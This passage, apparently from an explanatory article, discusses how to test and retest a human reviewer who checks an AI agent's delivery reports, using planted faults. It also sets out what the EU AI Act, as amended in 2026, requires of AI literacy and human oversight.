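The test may go out of date when the AI model changes. Peh and colleagues recommend treating a model change as a new version of the test, estimating every AI floor again and dropping questions that the new model can answer alone. They also recommend keeping some questions the same so that scores can be compared across versions.

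Ines could use the same idea to find out what Tom needs to relearn. Half of each retest could cover faults that come from the delivery data, and half could cover the new model's own mistakes. If his score falls only on the model's mistakes, he needs to learn about the model. If it also falls on the data faults, he is probably out of practice or paying less attention.

Ines shouldn't use a short retest to decide what Tom may release, though. Suppose the pass mark is seven faults out of ten. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of faults would fail about 12% of the time, and one who catches only 60% would pass about 38% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 28, those figures fall to about 4% and 13%. Ines can use a short test after each model change to find out what to teach, but a year of planted faults is a better basis for decisions about release.

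### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act includes duties concerning the competence of people who use or oversee AI, but a 2026 amendment weakened one of them and delayed others. Article 4 used to require organisations that provide AI systems or use them at work to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording.

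The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, requires organisations only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers explained that the earlier, stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies. An employer might therefore satisfy Article 4 by offering a suitable course, without testing whether anyone learned from it.

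The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, such as one that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Read literally, this requires the supervisor to have the competence, so a course that failed to produce it wouldn't be enough.

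According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets supervisors understand the systems' abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much. Awareness alone may not help much, since people in Vicente and Matute's largest experiment knew that the AI made errors and still often followed its bad advice.

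The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where other EU law already gives equal protection.

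An agent that reports late deliveries probably isn't high-risk, so in the EU, Ines's employer would mainly need to consider Article 4. If the company used an agent to rank job applicants, Articles 14 and 26 would apply as well. None of these articles sets out how to decide whether Tom is competent. Article 26 requires "necessary" competence and training but doesn't define either, and it sets no exam, minimum catch rate or retest date. It also doesn't explicitly mention time or subject knowledge, both of which Passi and Singh think a supervisor must have, although "necessary support" could include time.

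IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of meeting the Article 26 duty. A chart may show that a supervisor has the authority to stop an agent, but not that they would know when to do it. A record of the planted faults they caught and the sound reports they wrongly sent back would be better evidence, but the Act doesn't specify what results would be good enough.
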